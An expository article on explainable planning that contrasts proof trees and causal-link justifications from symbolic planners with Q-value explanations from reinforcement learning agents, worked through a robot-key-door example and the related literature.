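# When a Planner's Proof Explains an Agent's Action, and What a Learned Value Function Would Need to Match It

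## What do a planner's proof and a Q-value say about the same action?

Automated planning and reinforcement learning are two branches of artificial intelligence for problems in which an agent must take several actions in a row, and the early ones matter mostly for what they make possible later. In automated planning, a program called a symbolic planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It does this by reasoning over a written model of what each action needs and what it changes. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without such a model. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour until it tends to choose actions that lead to high rewards. An agent trained this way, usually a neural network, is called a learned agent.

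To explain why a planner took an action, we can trace a chain from the action to the goal: the action made a certain fact true, a later action needed that fact, and so on. For a learned agent that estimates rewards, we have only a number for each action it could take. Many researchers conclude from this that planners are interpretable and learned agents are not.

### The claim and the people who make it

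Fox, Long and Magazzeni wrote *Explainable Planning* (2017) in response to an explainable AI programme from DARPA, the American defence research agency. The programme dealt mainly with machine learning, and they agreed that machine learning needed the help, since it was not possible to understand fully why the Go-playing program AlphaGo chose a given move. They thought planning was "potentially well placed" to do better, partly because a planner works from a model that describes what can be done in a domain and contains no advice on how to decide. A user can therefore follow the model without knowing how the planner works. Most planners also make each choice by a fixed and repeatable mechanism. They described this mechanism as transparent to the programmer "at least", which makes it only plausible that someone could put parts of the reason into a form that a user might appreciate. Later versions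 of the claim tend to omit this reservation.

A year later, *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) dropped the "potentially". The organisers of a 2019 workshop at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, went further and described model-based approaches as "arguably better suited" for explanation than learning-based ones. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) quoted the workshop's statement and endorsed it for decisions that unfold over many steps. Its reasons mostly concern why people need explanations of long action sequences: the constraints are too complex to check by hand, and the user's understanding of the task may differ from the machine's model. These reasons don't show whether a planner's explanations are good.

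The other half of the claim comes largely from people who try to turn learned behaviour into readable rules. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) calls the behaviour that modern algorithms learn "black boxes that are hard to interpret". *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same complaint about neural networks, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refers to the agent's "opaque decision-making". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) calls the lack of transparency a critical limitation of reinforcement learning and proposes logical rules as a compact, readable abstraction.

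Some work fits neither half. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that learns an ordered list of logical rules without building a neural network, so anyone can inspect the rule behind each action. If that is right, agents are opaque because of how they store what they have learned, not simply because they learn from reward. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues argue that modern reasoning systems "can hardly be called explainable" merely because they manipulate symbols, although they speculate that such systems are more immediately intelligible than learned ones. The planning community has also moved towards treating the two kinds of agent together. ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026), the renamed successor of the 2019 workshop, includes both reinforcement learning and planning in its scope.

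### A robot, a key and a locked door

We can compare the two kinds of answer with a small example. A robot has to get into room B, but the door is locked. The robot can take a nearby key, unlock the door, and enter. It can also call a porter, who opens the door for a fee, or wait.

A planner needs a planning model, a written description of the facts, the actions, the starting state and the goal. For each action, the model lists preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal here is the fact in-B. The last column below gives rewards, which for now only the learned agent uses.

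| Action | Precondition | Effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-key | none | has-key | 0 |
| unlock | has-key | door-open | 0 |
| call-porter | none | door-open | −0.2 |
| enter | door-open | in-B | 1 |
| wait | none | none | 0 |

A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one where the goal holds. Two plans have no idle steps. One is take-key, unlock, enter; the other is call-porter, enter.

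Within a plan, a causal link is a record that one step supplies a fact that a later step, or the goal, needs. The plan with the key has three of them. Take-key supplies has-key to unlock, unlock supplies door-open to enter, and enter supplies in-B to the goal. Reading these links backwards from the goal gives a derivation that take-key contributes to it, which is the proof tree for take-key:

```
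in-B               the goal
└─ enter           gives in-B, needs door-open
   └─ unlock       gives door-open, needs has-key
      └─ take-key  gives has-key, needs nothing
```

This tree has a single branch because no action in the example has more than one precondition. If unlock also required the robot to be at the door, the tree would fork at unlock, and another step or the starting state would have to satisfy the second precondition.

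Chakraborti and colleagues describe following the causal links from an action to the goal as one of the best-known ways to answer the question "why is this action in this plan?". The answer is obvious in a case as short as this one, but the method becomes useful when an action is far from the later action it supports. Fox and colleagues give an example from electricity networks, where a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. An operator who looked only at the afternoon would have seen no reason for this step, but the network had to meet peak demand in the evening without overheating, and by then the load would be too high to change the configuration.

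Call-porter also has a proof tree, which is shorter because call-porter directly supplies door-open, a precondition of enter. Wait has no effects, so no causal link can start from it and it has no proof tree. Deleting wait from a plan never stops the plan from working.

### Where the proofs come from

The word "proof" has a literal basis here, because some of the earliest planners were theorem provers. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, extended resolution, a standard method of automated proof, to problems in which actions change the state of the world. Green's program, QA3, solved puzzles such as the monkey and bananas, in which a monkey has to work out how to reach fruit hanging overhead. The program constructed its solution in the course of proving that one exists, so in that setting the plan and the proof are hardly separate.

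Proof and the search for a plan were separated soon afterwards. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a problem solver that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the initial description of the world to one in which it can prove the goal. It still used a theorem prover, but only within one description of the world at a time, while a separate search selected which actions to try. We can still show that a plan from such a system is correct from the preconditions and effects of its actions, but the argument no longer has to follow the steps by which the program found the plan.

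The habit of calling a proof tree an explanation also comes from explanation-based learning, which Tom Mitchell and colleagues set out in *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986). A program of this type receives one example of a concept and a set of rules about the domain. It uses the rules to prove that the example fits the concept, then keeps only the general conditions on which the proof relied. Applied to the robot, it might infer from one success that any key that fits a door will work. Mitchell and colleagues called the proof the "explanation" of why the example fitted the concept. They did not mean it as an account of how anyone had reached a decision.

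### The same choice in numbers

Reinforcement learning models the situation as a Markov decision process, which Coppens and colleagues define by five components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent does not know T or R at first. In the robot's case, a state is the list of facts that hold at a given moment, and each action has only one possible outcome, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1.

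The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. From time t onwards, the quantity that the agent tries to maximise on average is

R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.9, the reward of 1 for entering room B is worth 1 if the robot enters now, 0.9 if it enters one step from now, and 0.81 if it enters two steps from now.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. A function that gives such values, whether for states alone or for pairs of a state and an action, is a value function. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values available one step later:

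Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Each of the robot's actions has only one possible outcome in a given state, so the sum reduces to a single term. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best action in the state it leads to.

The numbers follow by working backwards. We can suppose that the task ends when the robot is inside. With the door open, entering is worth 1. With the key in hand and the door still locked, unlocking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. At the start, before the robot has done anything, three actions are available:

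- take-key: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- wait: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729
- call-porter: −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.70

A learned agent cannot compute this sum directly because it lacks T and R. It has to estimate the values from many attempts at the task, and a neural network that stores the estimates will only approximate them. But if learning goes well, the agent ends up with something close to these three numbers, and picking the action with the highest value means taking the key.

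So a planner that returned the plan with the key and a well-trained learned agent begin with the same action. What they can offer in support of it is quite different:

| Action at the start | Proof that it serves the goal | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| take-key | yes, by way of unlock and enter | 0.81 |
| wait | none | 0.729 |
| call-porter | yes, by way of enter | 0.70 |

The wait row is surprising because waiting does nothing to get the robot into room B, yet it has a higher value than call-porter, which opens the door at once. A robot that waits can still take the key on its next move, and the delay lowers its value by only a tenth of 0.81, or 0.081. Calling the porter gets the robot inside one step sooner than using the key, which adds 0.09, but the call itself subtracts 0.2. The value of waiting comes entirely from what the robot does afterward, so a high Q-value doesn't show that an action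 contributes to the goal.

The proof trees, by contrast, show how each of the two actions leads into room B but contain no reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose the porter's fee falls to 0.05. Call-porter is then worth 0.85 and becomes the best action, but both proof trees stay the same. Changing the discount can have the same effect. At γ = 0.6 and the original fee, take-key is worth 0.36 and call-porter is worth 0.40.

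Planners can also rank actions. The definition of a planning problem that Chakraborti and colleagues use gives every action a cost, which lets a planner compare whole plans. A planner that minimizes the number of steps would call the porter, and one that minimizes the total fee would take the key. But this ranking comes from comparing plans, so it cannot be found by studying only the chain from take-key to the goal.

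A Q-value doesn't show how an action helps. If the door has a keypad instead, the robot can look up a code and then type it in. When those two steps also carry no penalty, looking up the code is worth 0.81, exactly as much as taking the key. The number doesn't show whether the robot is getting a key or a code, or that a door is involved. Examining the network's inputs may not help much. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that feature attribution, which scores how strongly each input influenced a network's output, may reveal what led the network to select an action but does not make clear how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective. A causal link records that contribution.

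### What the question "why?" asks for

How good either answer is depends on what the person wanted to know. Someone who asks "Why did you take the key?" may want a justification, which shows that the action serves the goal, given the model. The proof tree is a complete justification, but the value 0.81 is a poor one because the wait action has nearly as high a value and serves no goal.

The same words can also express surprise. Fox and colleagues note that when a plan is short and easy to follow, someone who asks why the agent did one thing probably expected it to do another. The person then wants a contrastive explanation, which explains why the agent took this action rather than that one. Chakraborti and colleagues call the expected alternative the foil. An answer has to show that the foil fails or does no better, which requires some measure for comparing the two. For the robot and the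 porter, the Q-values of 0.81 and 0.70 provide that comparison directly. But the person would probably have liked to hear that the difference of 0.11 is a fee of 0.2 minus the 0.09 the robot gains by arriving a step sooner, and the Q-values don't include that breakdown.

A planner can answer contrastive questions by planning again. In XAI-Plan, a system built by Borgo and colleagues, the user picks an action from the plan and a replacement for it, and the planner looks for a new plan that contains the replacement. Even with a perfect model, the new plan may not address what the user meant to ask. In one of their examples, a plan uses two trucks to deliver two packages. The user would like to keep a truck in reserve, and so asks for the first package to go into the truck that carries the second. The planner starts from scratch, puts the first package into that truck and moves the second to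 the other one, so both trucks still leave. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the same approach, changing the model and planning again, to systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change.

Finally, the question may be about what inside the agent produced the action. An answer is a causal explanation, and it is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the action. The planning literature has made this distinction from early on. Fox and colleagues separate making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions, and Borgo and colleagues likewise treat how a plan works and why it was suggested as different problems. However, the terminology varies. Borgo and colleagues call a successful comparison with the user's alternative a "justification", while stricter usage would call it a contrastive explanation.

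A faithful account of why an action was chosen may not tell people what they wanted to know. Many planners choose actions that reduce an estimated distance to the goal, and Fox and colleagues warn that "because it got me closer to the goal" is no answer to someone who asks why. Čyras and colleagues describe a similar problem with the first expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. These systems could list the rules that had led to a decision, but not the system's general goals or its strategy for solving the problem. The learned robot has much the same problem. If it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, then it took the key because that action's Q-value, 0.81, was the highest of the three, which doesn't tell the person who asked what the key was for.

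## How is a proof for an action built, and what does it prove?

The proof tree for take-key shows what the key was for, and anyone can draw it by hand for a three-step plan. *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) presents a program that finds such derivations in longer plans and writes them as proofs in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there is". Each proof concludes that some step is "necessary" to the plan.

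### Four reasons for a step

The planner they used connects steps in two ways. It matches effects with preconditions, as in the robot example. It can also start from an outline that contains abstract steps, such as "send the picture", and break each one into smaller steps by following a stored recipe, called a method. The planner records the first kind of connection as a causal link, CR(s, p, s′), which means that step s supplies the fact p to step s′. It records the second as DR(s, m, s′), which means that it added step s when it used method m to break down the abstract step s′.

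Nec(s) stands for "step s is necessary", and there are four ways to derive it:

| Why the step is in the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| It supplies a goal | CR(s, g, goal) ⇒ Nec(s) |
| It supplies a precondition of a necessary step | CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s) |
| It belongs to the original outline | DR(s, m_top, top) ⇒ Nec(s) |
| It is part of a necessary abstract step | DR(s, m, s′) and Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s) |

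Here "top" is an imaginary step that stands for the whole task, and m_top is the method that breaks the task into the outline. Every rule has the form "if this holds, the step is necessary", so the only kind of inference a proof needs is inferring B from A and "if A then B".

The main example in the paper is a plan for sending a photograph from a smartphone. The user opens the photo album, selects a picture, presses "send by e-mail", chooses a recipient and presses "send". Someone might ask why the plan contains the step enterAlbum. The proof has eight lines, given here from the premises to the conclusion:

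1. The abstract step sendPic belongs to the original outline (a record).
2. So sendPic is necessary.
3. The planner added pressSendByEMail when it broke down sendPic (a record).
4. So pressSendByEMail is necessary.
5. The step selectPic supplies PicSelected, a precondition of pressSendByEMail (a record).
6. So selectPic is necessary.
7. The step enterAlbum supplies InAlbumMode, a precondition of selectPic (a record).
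8. So enterAlbum is necessary.

The user opens the album to select a picture, and selects the picture so that they can press "send by e-mail". Pressing it is part of the task, which is to send the picture.

The proof follows one reason for one step. Its rules assume, rather than prove, that the other preconditions along the way hold and that the whole plan works. A record that covers the whole plan existed twenty years earlier. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, stored every causal link in a plan and called the result an "explanation of correctness". For the record to be consistent, some link must support each precondition and each goal, no step may undo a fact while a later step still needs it, and every link must lead to a goal, directly or through other links. They used the record to repair old plans, not to answer people's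 questions. If someone withdraws a goal, the links that served only that goal no longer lead to any goal, and their program PRIAR can delete the steps those links come from. In their tests, repairing old plans reduced the computation needed for planning by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

### Too many proofs

Finding one proof is easy. The planner added nearly every step either to supply a fact or to break down an abstract step, so the program can follow any link forward without reaching a dead end. The difficulty is that there are usually many links to follow. Even enterAlbum has a second proof, because it is part of the abstract step displayPic, which supplies the selected picture to sendPic.

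Seegebarth and colleagues counted the proofs for one plan in the smartphone domain. The plan had 26 primitive steps, and the planner had broken down 21 abstract steps to produce them, so there were 47 steps to explain. The program had two seconds per step on an ordinary desktop computer to find as many proofs as it could. It found between 1 and 8,147 proofs per step, with an average of 961. A few steps account for most of the proofs. About half the steps had 58 or fewer, and six had only one. The program finished its search for 37 steps. It ran out of time on the other ten, including the one with 8,147 proofs, so that step may have more.

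The number of chains linking a step to the goal can grow exponentially with the step's distance from the goal. If every step supplies facts to two later steps, a step ten links from the goal has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 chains to it, and each additional link doubles the count.

All of these proofs are correct, but a thousand are too many to read, and some are poor answers. For example, one proof justifies the step sendPic by the stated goal of having the picture attached to an e-mail, but that isn't why people send pictures. Seegebarth and colleagues added a definition to the planning model under which attaching the picture and sending the e-mail together count as transferring the picture, so the program can give the transfer as the reason.

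For the general case, they only listed considerations, such as the length of the proof, whether the user knows the steps it mentions, how important those steps are, and how much detail the user needs. They also suggested leaving out steps that the user could fill in, and admitted that this technically destroys the correctness of the proof. So logic determines which explanations are available, but choosing one to give the user requires other criteria.

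### Necessary to this plan or to every plan

Seegebarth and colleagues call a step necessary if removing it from the plan would stop the plan from working. A different plan might not need that step. If we delete take-key from the robot's plan, the robot has no key for unlock and the plan fails. But the plan in which the robot calls the porter never uses the key.

An action landmark is an action that every plan must contain. In the robot's task, enter is a landmark because no other action gets the robot into room B, but take-key is not. Facts can be landmarks too. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning questions used to test language models, defines fact landmarks as facts that must become true at some point in every plan. When the door starts locked, door-open is a landmark but has-key is not.

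We can test whether an action is a landmark by deleting it from the planning model and planning again. Sarwar uses this procedure to explain why a plan uses an action "rather than not being used". The planner finds no plan without enter, so enter is a landmark, but take-key is not, because the planner can call the porter instead. A proof that an action is necessary within one plan does not cover this alternative.

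### Unlocking an open door

Even the weaker meaning of "necessary" doesn't always follow from the rules. For example, a planner may return take-key, unlock, enter when the door to room B is already open. The first two steps are then redundant, and *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) points out that planners that accept any working plan often leave such steps in.

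The door is open in the starting state, so that state could supply door-open to enter. But unlock also has door-open as an effect, and nothing closes the door before the robot enters, so a causal link from unlock to enter is equally legitimate. Some planners don't record causal links, so a program has to work them out afterwards. Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, describe a common way to do this, which credits each fact to the nearest earlier step that produces it, in this case unlock. The rules then prove that enter, unlock and take-key are all necessary, although the robot could have entered without taking the key or unlocking the door.

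This gap was known long before 2012. Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, call an action "backward justified" if it supplies a fact to the goal or to another backward-justified action, which is essentially what the two causal rules establish. Their counterexample is a plan for getting a cup of hot water that pours water from an already hot kettle into the cup and then puts the cup in a microwave. Microwaving is the last step that makes the water hot, so it counts as backward justified even though the water was already hot.

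They also define a stricter notion, in which an action is well-justified if removing it would make the plan fail. In the open-door plan, unlock is not well-justified. *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) pairs this with a stricter kind of causal link. A link is required if neither an earlier action nor the initial state could have supplied the fact in time for the step that needs it. The link from unlock to enter is not required, because the door was open from the start.

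But take-key passes the stricter test. If we remove only take-key, the robot reaches unlock without a key and the plan fails. So take-key is well-justified and has a required link to unlock, although unlock does nothing useful. Sreedharan and colleagues note in a remark that a well-justified action need not belong to a chain of required links that reaches the goal.

To catch the useless key, we have to remove the action together with the steps that can no longer run without it, and then check whether the plan still works. Fink and Yang call an action that survives this test greedily justified. The three tests give different results for the open-door plan:

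| Test | take-key | unlock | enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causal chain leads to the goal | passes | passes | passes |
| Removing the action alone breaks the plan | passes | fails | passes |
| Removing it with the steps that depend on it breaks the plan | fails | fails | passes |

The strictest standard is perfect justification, under which no group of actions can be removed from the plan without breaking it. Checking a plan against this standard is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every long plan. The tests in the table take polynomial time. According to *ACPBench*, optimal plans meet the standard, at least if every action has a positive cost. In the robot's task, taking the key and unlocking are free, so a plan that minimises fees may still include them unnecessarily.

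A user can even get a planner to include an unnecessary action and link it to the goal through a causal chain. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a way to make a planner include an action the user suggests and have it contribute causally to a goal, but warns that the action may still belong to a group of steps the plan could do without.

Researchers now look for similar mistakes in learned systems. *LAMB* (2026) sorts the redundant actions of language-model agents into five categories. One of them, "repeated operation", covers actions whose effect already holds, as when the robot unlocks an open door. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a model must explain how one step in a video made the next one possible. For full credit, the model must identify what changed in the world and which precondition the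 change satisfied, not just that one step followed the other.

### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

So far, each action has had one outcome. In many tasks, an action can have several possible outcomes, so the agent needs a policy instead of a fixed plan. Removing an action from a policy is harder to define. If we delete the instruction for one state, the agent stops when it reaches that state, so nearly every action would count as necessary.

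Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at traces, the possible courses of events when the agent follows the policy. They remove the action from every trace that runs from the state where the agent takes it to the goal. The action is required if none of the shortened sequences could be carried out successfully. When every action has only one outcome, being required is the same as being well-justified.

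There may be a very large number of traces, so their program doesn't check them one by one. It keeps two copies of every fact. One copy tracks the state the policy has reached, which determines the next action. The other tracks the facts that are available to satisfy preconditions and reach the goal. The action being tested changes only the first copy, so the policy continues as if the action had worked, but later steps can't use its effects. The program then turns each possible outcome into a separate action that an ordinary planner can choose, and runs the planner to search for a way to reach the goal. If no plan exists, the action is required.

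In the locked-door example, take-key moves the policy on to unlock, but unlock needs a key that isn't available. The planner finds no way to the goal, so take-key is required. If the door is already open and the policy has the robot take the key and then enter, the planner can still reach the goal without the key, so take-key is not required.

The paper's example is a policy for getting to the office in time to park. The first action is to order a dozen donuts. The baker sends either maple-glazed donuts or strawberry ones with a milkshake coupon. One security guard, Carl, can be bribed only with maple-glazed donuts. Another, Jake, accepts a strawberry donut if it comes with coffee. The two outcomes lead to different routes, and the order supplies different facts on each, but a guard takes a bribe on both. The explanation therefore links the order to the first fact that every successful trace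 needs and that none can reach without the order. The full chain is that ordering the donuts gets the guard bribed, which gets the car into the executive parking spot, which gets the user into the executive elevator, which leads to the office.

This definition is very strict. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can reach its goal without containing a single required action. The same is true of ordinary plans. If the robot's goal were only to have the door open, and its plan called the porter twice, we could remove either call, so neither is required, even though the robot needs one of them.

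The definition also excludes precautions. Suppose a driver picks up a spare tyre in case of a puncture. In at least one trace there is no puncture and the driver arrives without using the spare, so picking it up is not required. This holds even if a puncture is almost certain, because the definition doesn't include probability. Most people would still accept "in case of a puncture" as a good reason. Sreedharan and colleagues mention weaker definitions, such as being needed in at least one trace, and leave them for future work.

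Most of the actions they tested were required. They ran the program on policies that a planner produced for 61 standard problems in five domains. The average share of required actions was between 94% and 100% in four domains and about 75% in the fifth, Exploding Blocksworld, in which blocks may explode when the agent puts them down. The program took less than five seconds on average to find a causal link in every domain except Triangle Tireworld, where it took about three minutes, mainly because the largest problem had close to 400,000 facts.

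Zhang and Darwiche (2024), in *Which Actions Are Always Necessary in Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning?*, start from a single trace and ask which of its actions the agent would have needed however things turned out. In their example, a car drives from A to B and gets a flat tyre. The driver picks up a spare, changes the tyre, and drives on through C to E. All five actions were necessary on this trip, but only the three drives are always necessary, since the tyre might have survived the first one. Whether an action counts as necessary can also depend on the starting point. Changing the tyre is required under the definition of Sreedharan and colleagues because they start from the moment when the tyre is already flat.

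Their method can also find groups of actions where the agent needs at least one action from the group. In one example, a hot block has to explode before it is safe to put on the table, and the agent places it on two other blocks in turn. Neither placement is always necessary, but the agent needs at least one of them to succeed. This kind of explanation would also work for the robot that calls the porter twice.

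Sreedharan and colleagues write that their results apply directly to reinforcement learning, once someone maps the problem to a symbolic model in which every outcome with a non-zero probability is a possible effect. This would work for the learned robot. Its policy is to take the key, unlock the door and enter, and the program could prove that take-key is required. The Q-values would affect the proof only by determining the policy, so any other numbers that led to the same choices would give the same result.

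The mapping is the difficult part. Someone has to write down the facts, preconditions and effects that the learned agent never had, and the program needs a separate entry for every state the policy covers. This is easy for a robot and a door but would be very hard for an agent that acts on camera images. All the policies in the experiments came from a planner, so the paper doesn't test the claim about reinforcement learning.

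### Correct links that give the wrong reason

A link can be required and still make a bad explanation. Lindner and Olz describe a robot that has to serve a coke and keep coke in the fridge at all times. The fridge holds one coke, and the robot can refill it only when it is empty. The robot therefore serves the coke first and then refills the fridge. Serving the coke empties the fridge, which meets the precondition for refilling it, and refilling achieves a goal. If we read this chain in the usual way, the robot served the coke in order to have coke in the fridge.

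No step in this plan is redundant, so stricter tests of necessity don't help. The empty fridge makes the refill both possible and necessary, but a causal link records only that it makes the refill possible. Lindner and Olz call a fact a demander of an action if, had the fact been false at that point, some selection of the later steps would have reached the goal without the action. The empty fridge is a demander of the refill because the robot would not have needed to refill the fridge if it had still held coke. The robot can then explain that serving the coke left the fridge empty, which required a refill.

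Their definition also covers reasons that involve no causal link. For example, a robot passes too close to someone and apologizes. It can apologize at any time, so the near miss isn't a precondition of the apology and no causal link connects them. But without the near miss, the apology would have been unnecessary. Deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, although computing and wording all the explanations for a real robot's three-step plan took 120 milliseconds. Lindner and Olz leave open what to do when two actions achieve the same goal, and when it is safe to skip the middle of a chain.

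The wording of the goal matters too. In another of their examples, a robot moves a chair from an office into a hallway. If the goal is to clear the office, the chair's being there is the reason for the move, but if the goal is to have the chair in the hallway, its being in the office merely makes the same move possible.

*Polyscene* (2026) builds causal requirements into the planning problem. It writes links and chains as formulas in temporal logic, which describes what must hold over the course of a plan. Sreedharan and colleagues had suggested temporal logic for expressing their own links. The formulas in *Polyscene* can require every event that nobody caused to lead to a later action by one of the characters. These requirements guarantee that the plan contains a connection of the right form, but not that a person would accept the connection as a reason.

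Other work adds information that a chain of causal links doesn't contain. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions, the answer to "why did you do X?" can include the agent's goal, the conditions it believed were true, and its preferences among the options. The robot's explanation would include its preference for the key over the porter's fee. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues) studies how people explain why one plan is better than another, which causal links can't show either.

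Other actions serve a goal by giving the agent information. If the robot doesn't know whether the door is locked, it makes sense to try the handle first. Trying the handle doesn't change the door, so no causal link can start from that action in a model that contains only facts about the world. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) uses a logic that also represents what the agent knows, and explains a failed plan by the missing actions or knowledge. If two corrected plans both work and differ only in that one includes information-gathering steps, it prefers the plan with those steps. *LAMB* likewise doesn't count an action as redundant if it reveals something new.

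## Does the proof show why the planner chose this action?

A program can prove that take-key serves the goal from just the planning model and the finished plan, without any information about how the planner found the plan. But someone who asks why the planner chose the key may want that information, which depends on how the planner searches.

### Links made during the search and links added later

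The planner that Seegebarth and colleagues used builds its plan partly by recording causal links. This type of planner keeps a list of facts that the plan needs but nothing yet supplies. For the robot, the list starts with only in-B. The planner adds enter to supply in-B, which puts door-open on the list. It adds unlock to supply door-open, which puts has-key on the list, and then it adds take-key to supply has-key. It stores a causal link each time it adds an action.

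Here the proof tree for take-key, read from the goal down, follows the planner's decisions in the order it made them. The planner added take-key because unlock needed a key, and the link records that decision. This is about as close as a proof can come to a faithful causal explanation.

The links only partly explain why the planner chose an action. When door-open was on the list, the planner could have added call-porter, and the links don't record why it added unlock instead. A step may also supply several facts, and the links don't show which of them led the planner to add it. And when a step has hundreds of proofs, most of them can't be how the planner arrived at it. Seegebarth and colleagues promise that their explanations are correct with respect to the planner, but they mean that the explanations are valid whenever the planner returns only plans that work.

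A typical planner instead uses heuristic search, as Čyras and colleagues note, relying on estimates to decide where to look. Many such planners search forwards from the starting state. They try the available actions, estimate how far each resulting state is from the goal, and continue from the most promising one. They store states and scores, but usually no causal links, so anyone who wants a proof has to work the links out from the finished plan.

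The proof is a post-hoc explanation, because the process that built it took no part in the decision. For example, in the plan that unlocks an open door, take-key has a proof if we credit door-open to the nearest earlier step that produces it, but not if we credit it to the starting state. The planner did the same thing in both cases, so the results differ only because we assigned credit differently.

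### What does the choosing

Planners commonly estimate the distance to the goal by solving a simplified problem in which no action makes a fact false. For example, a robot that goes from the hall to the kitchen counts as being in both rooms. This problem is easier to solve, and the length or cost of its solution serves as the estimate. None of the actions in the robot's planning model makes a fact false, so the simplification changes nothing and we can treat the estimates as exact.

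The first action then depends on what the planner scores:

| What the planner scores | After take-key | After call-porter | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps still to take | 2 | 1 | call-porter |
| Fees paid so far plus fees still to pay | 0 | 0.2 | take-key |
| Fees still to pay | 0 | 0 | a tie |

The last row is a tie because the robot can enter for free once it has the key or has paid the porter. A planner that uses this score needs a rule for breaking ties. Suppose it takes whichever tied action comes first in the planning model, skips any action that leads back to a state it has already visited, and stops as soon as an action reaches the goal. We call this the greedy planner. With the actions in their original order, it returns take-key, unlock, enter. Moving call-porter to the top of the list changes the plan to call-porter, enter.

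One planner may take the key because it is free, and another because take-key comes first in a file. The proof tree for take-key is the same in both cases and contains neither fees nor the order of actions in the file.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* represents each planner as a function that takes a planning model and returns a plan, or returns nothing if the problem is too hard for that planner. The function depends on the planner's search strategy, its heuristic, and the time and memory available, so two planners can return different plans for the same model. A proof built from the model and the plan leaves out these facts about the planner.

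A forward-search planner often estimates the distance to the goal by solving the simplified problem, and that solution may contain take-key, unlock and enter in the same order as the proof. In that case, something like the causal chain did contribute to the score. But the planner reduces the solution to a number and computes a new solution for the next state, and none of these solutions has to match the plan it finally returns.

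### The same proof for a different agent

In the planner's place, the learned robot takes the key because that action has the highest Q-value, then unlocks the door and enters. The world and the actions are the same, so the same proof is valid for its action. The proof would also be valid for a robot that replays a recording of the three moves, or for one that happens to pick them at random.

This swap shows that a proof's validity can't be evidence of why the agent chose its action. The proof doesn't refer to the agent's inner workings, so we can replace them without affecting it. The proof can still be a fairly good report of what happened if the planner stored the links as it went along. But we know this from how the planner works, not from the proof.

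Philosophers have discussed the same problem in people. In his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Donald Davidson argued that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the action. He was disagreeing with several philosophers of the mid-twentieth century, who held that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, and that reasons are not causes. On Davidson's account, a reason consists of wanting something, in a broad sense, and believing that the action will serve it. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without acting for that reason. For example, a woman who wants exercise and has run out of milk walks to the shop. Both are good reasons for the walk, but she may have gone only for the milk. If so, Davidson would say that only that reason caused her to go.

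A proof tree establishes something like the first half of this. If we treat the goal as the want and the planning model as the belief, the proof shows that there was a reason to take the key, but not that the agent took the key because of that reason.

### Are the goal and the model causes?

A good defense of planners is that the goal and the planning model are inputs to the program, so they are among the causes of whatever it returns. This could be true even if nobody computed the proof until later. The learned robot has no written goal or model that could cause its actions in this way.

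We can test the reply by changing the model and running the planner again. An exhaustive planner compares all possible plans and picks the one with the lowest total fee, or the one with fewer steps if fees are equal. It returns the plan take-key, unlock, enter. If we delete has-key from the preconditions of unlock, it returns unlock, enter. So the planner originally took the key because unlock required it. The proof is built after planning, since this planner stores no links, but it still identifies the precondition that made take-key part of the plan.

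After the same deletion, the greedy planner still takes the key before it unlocks the door, because take-key comes first in the list and every score is zero. In the original problem, its action had a valid proof and was well-justified, since the plan would have failed without the key. In Davidson's terms, there was a reason to take the key, but the order of the list, rather than that reason, caused the planner to take it.

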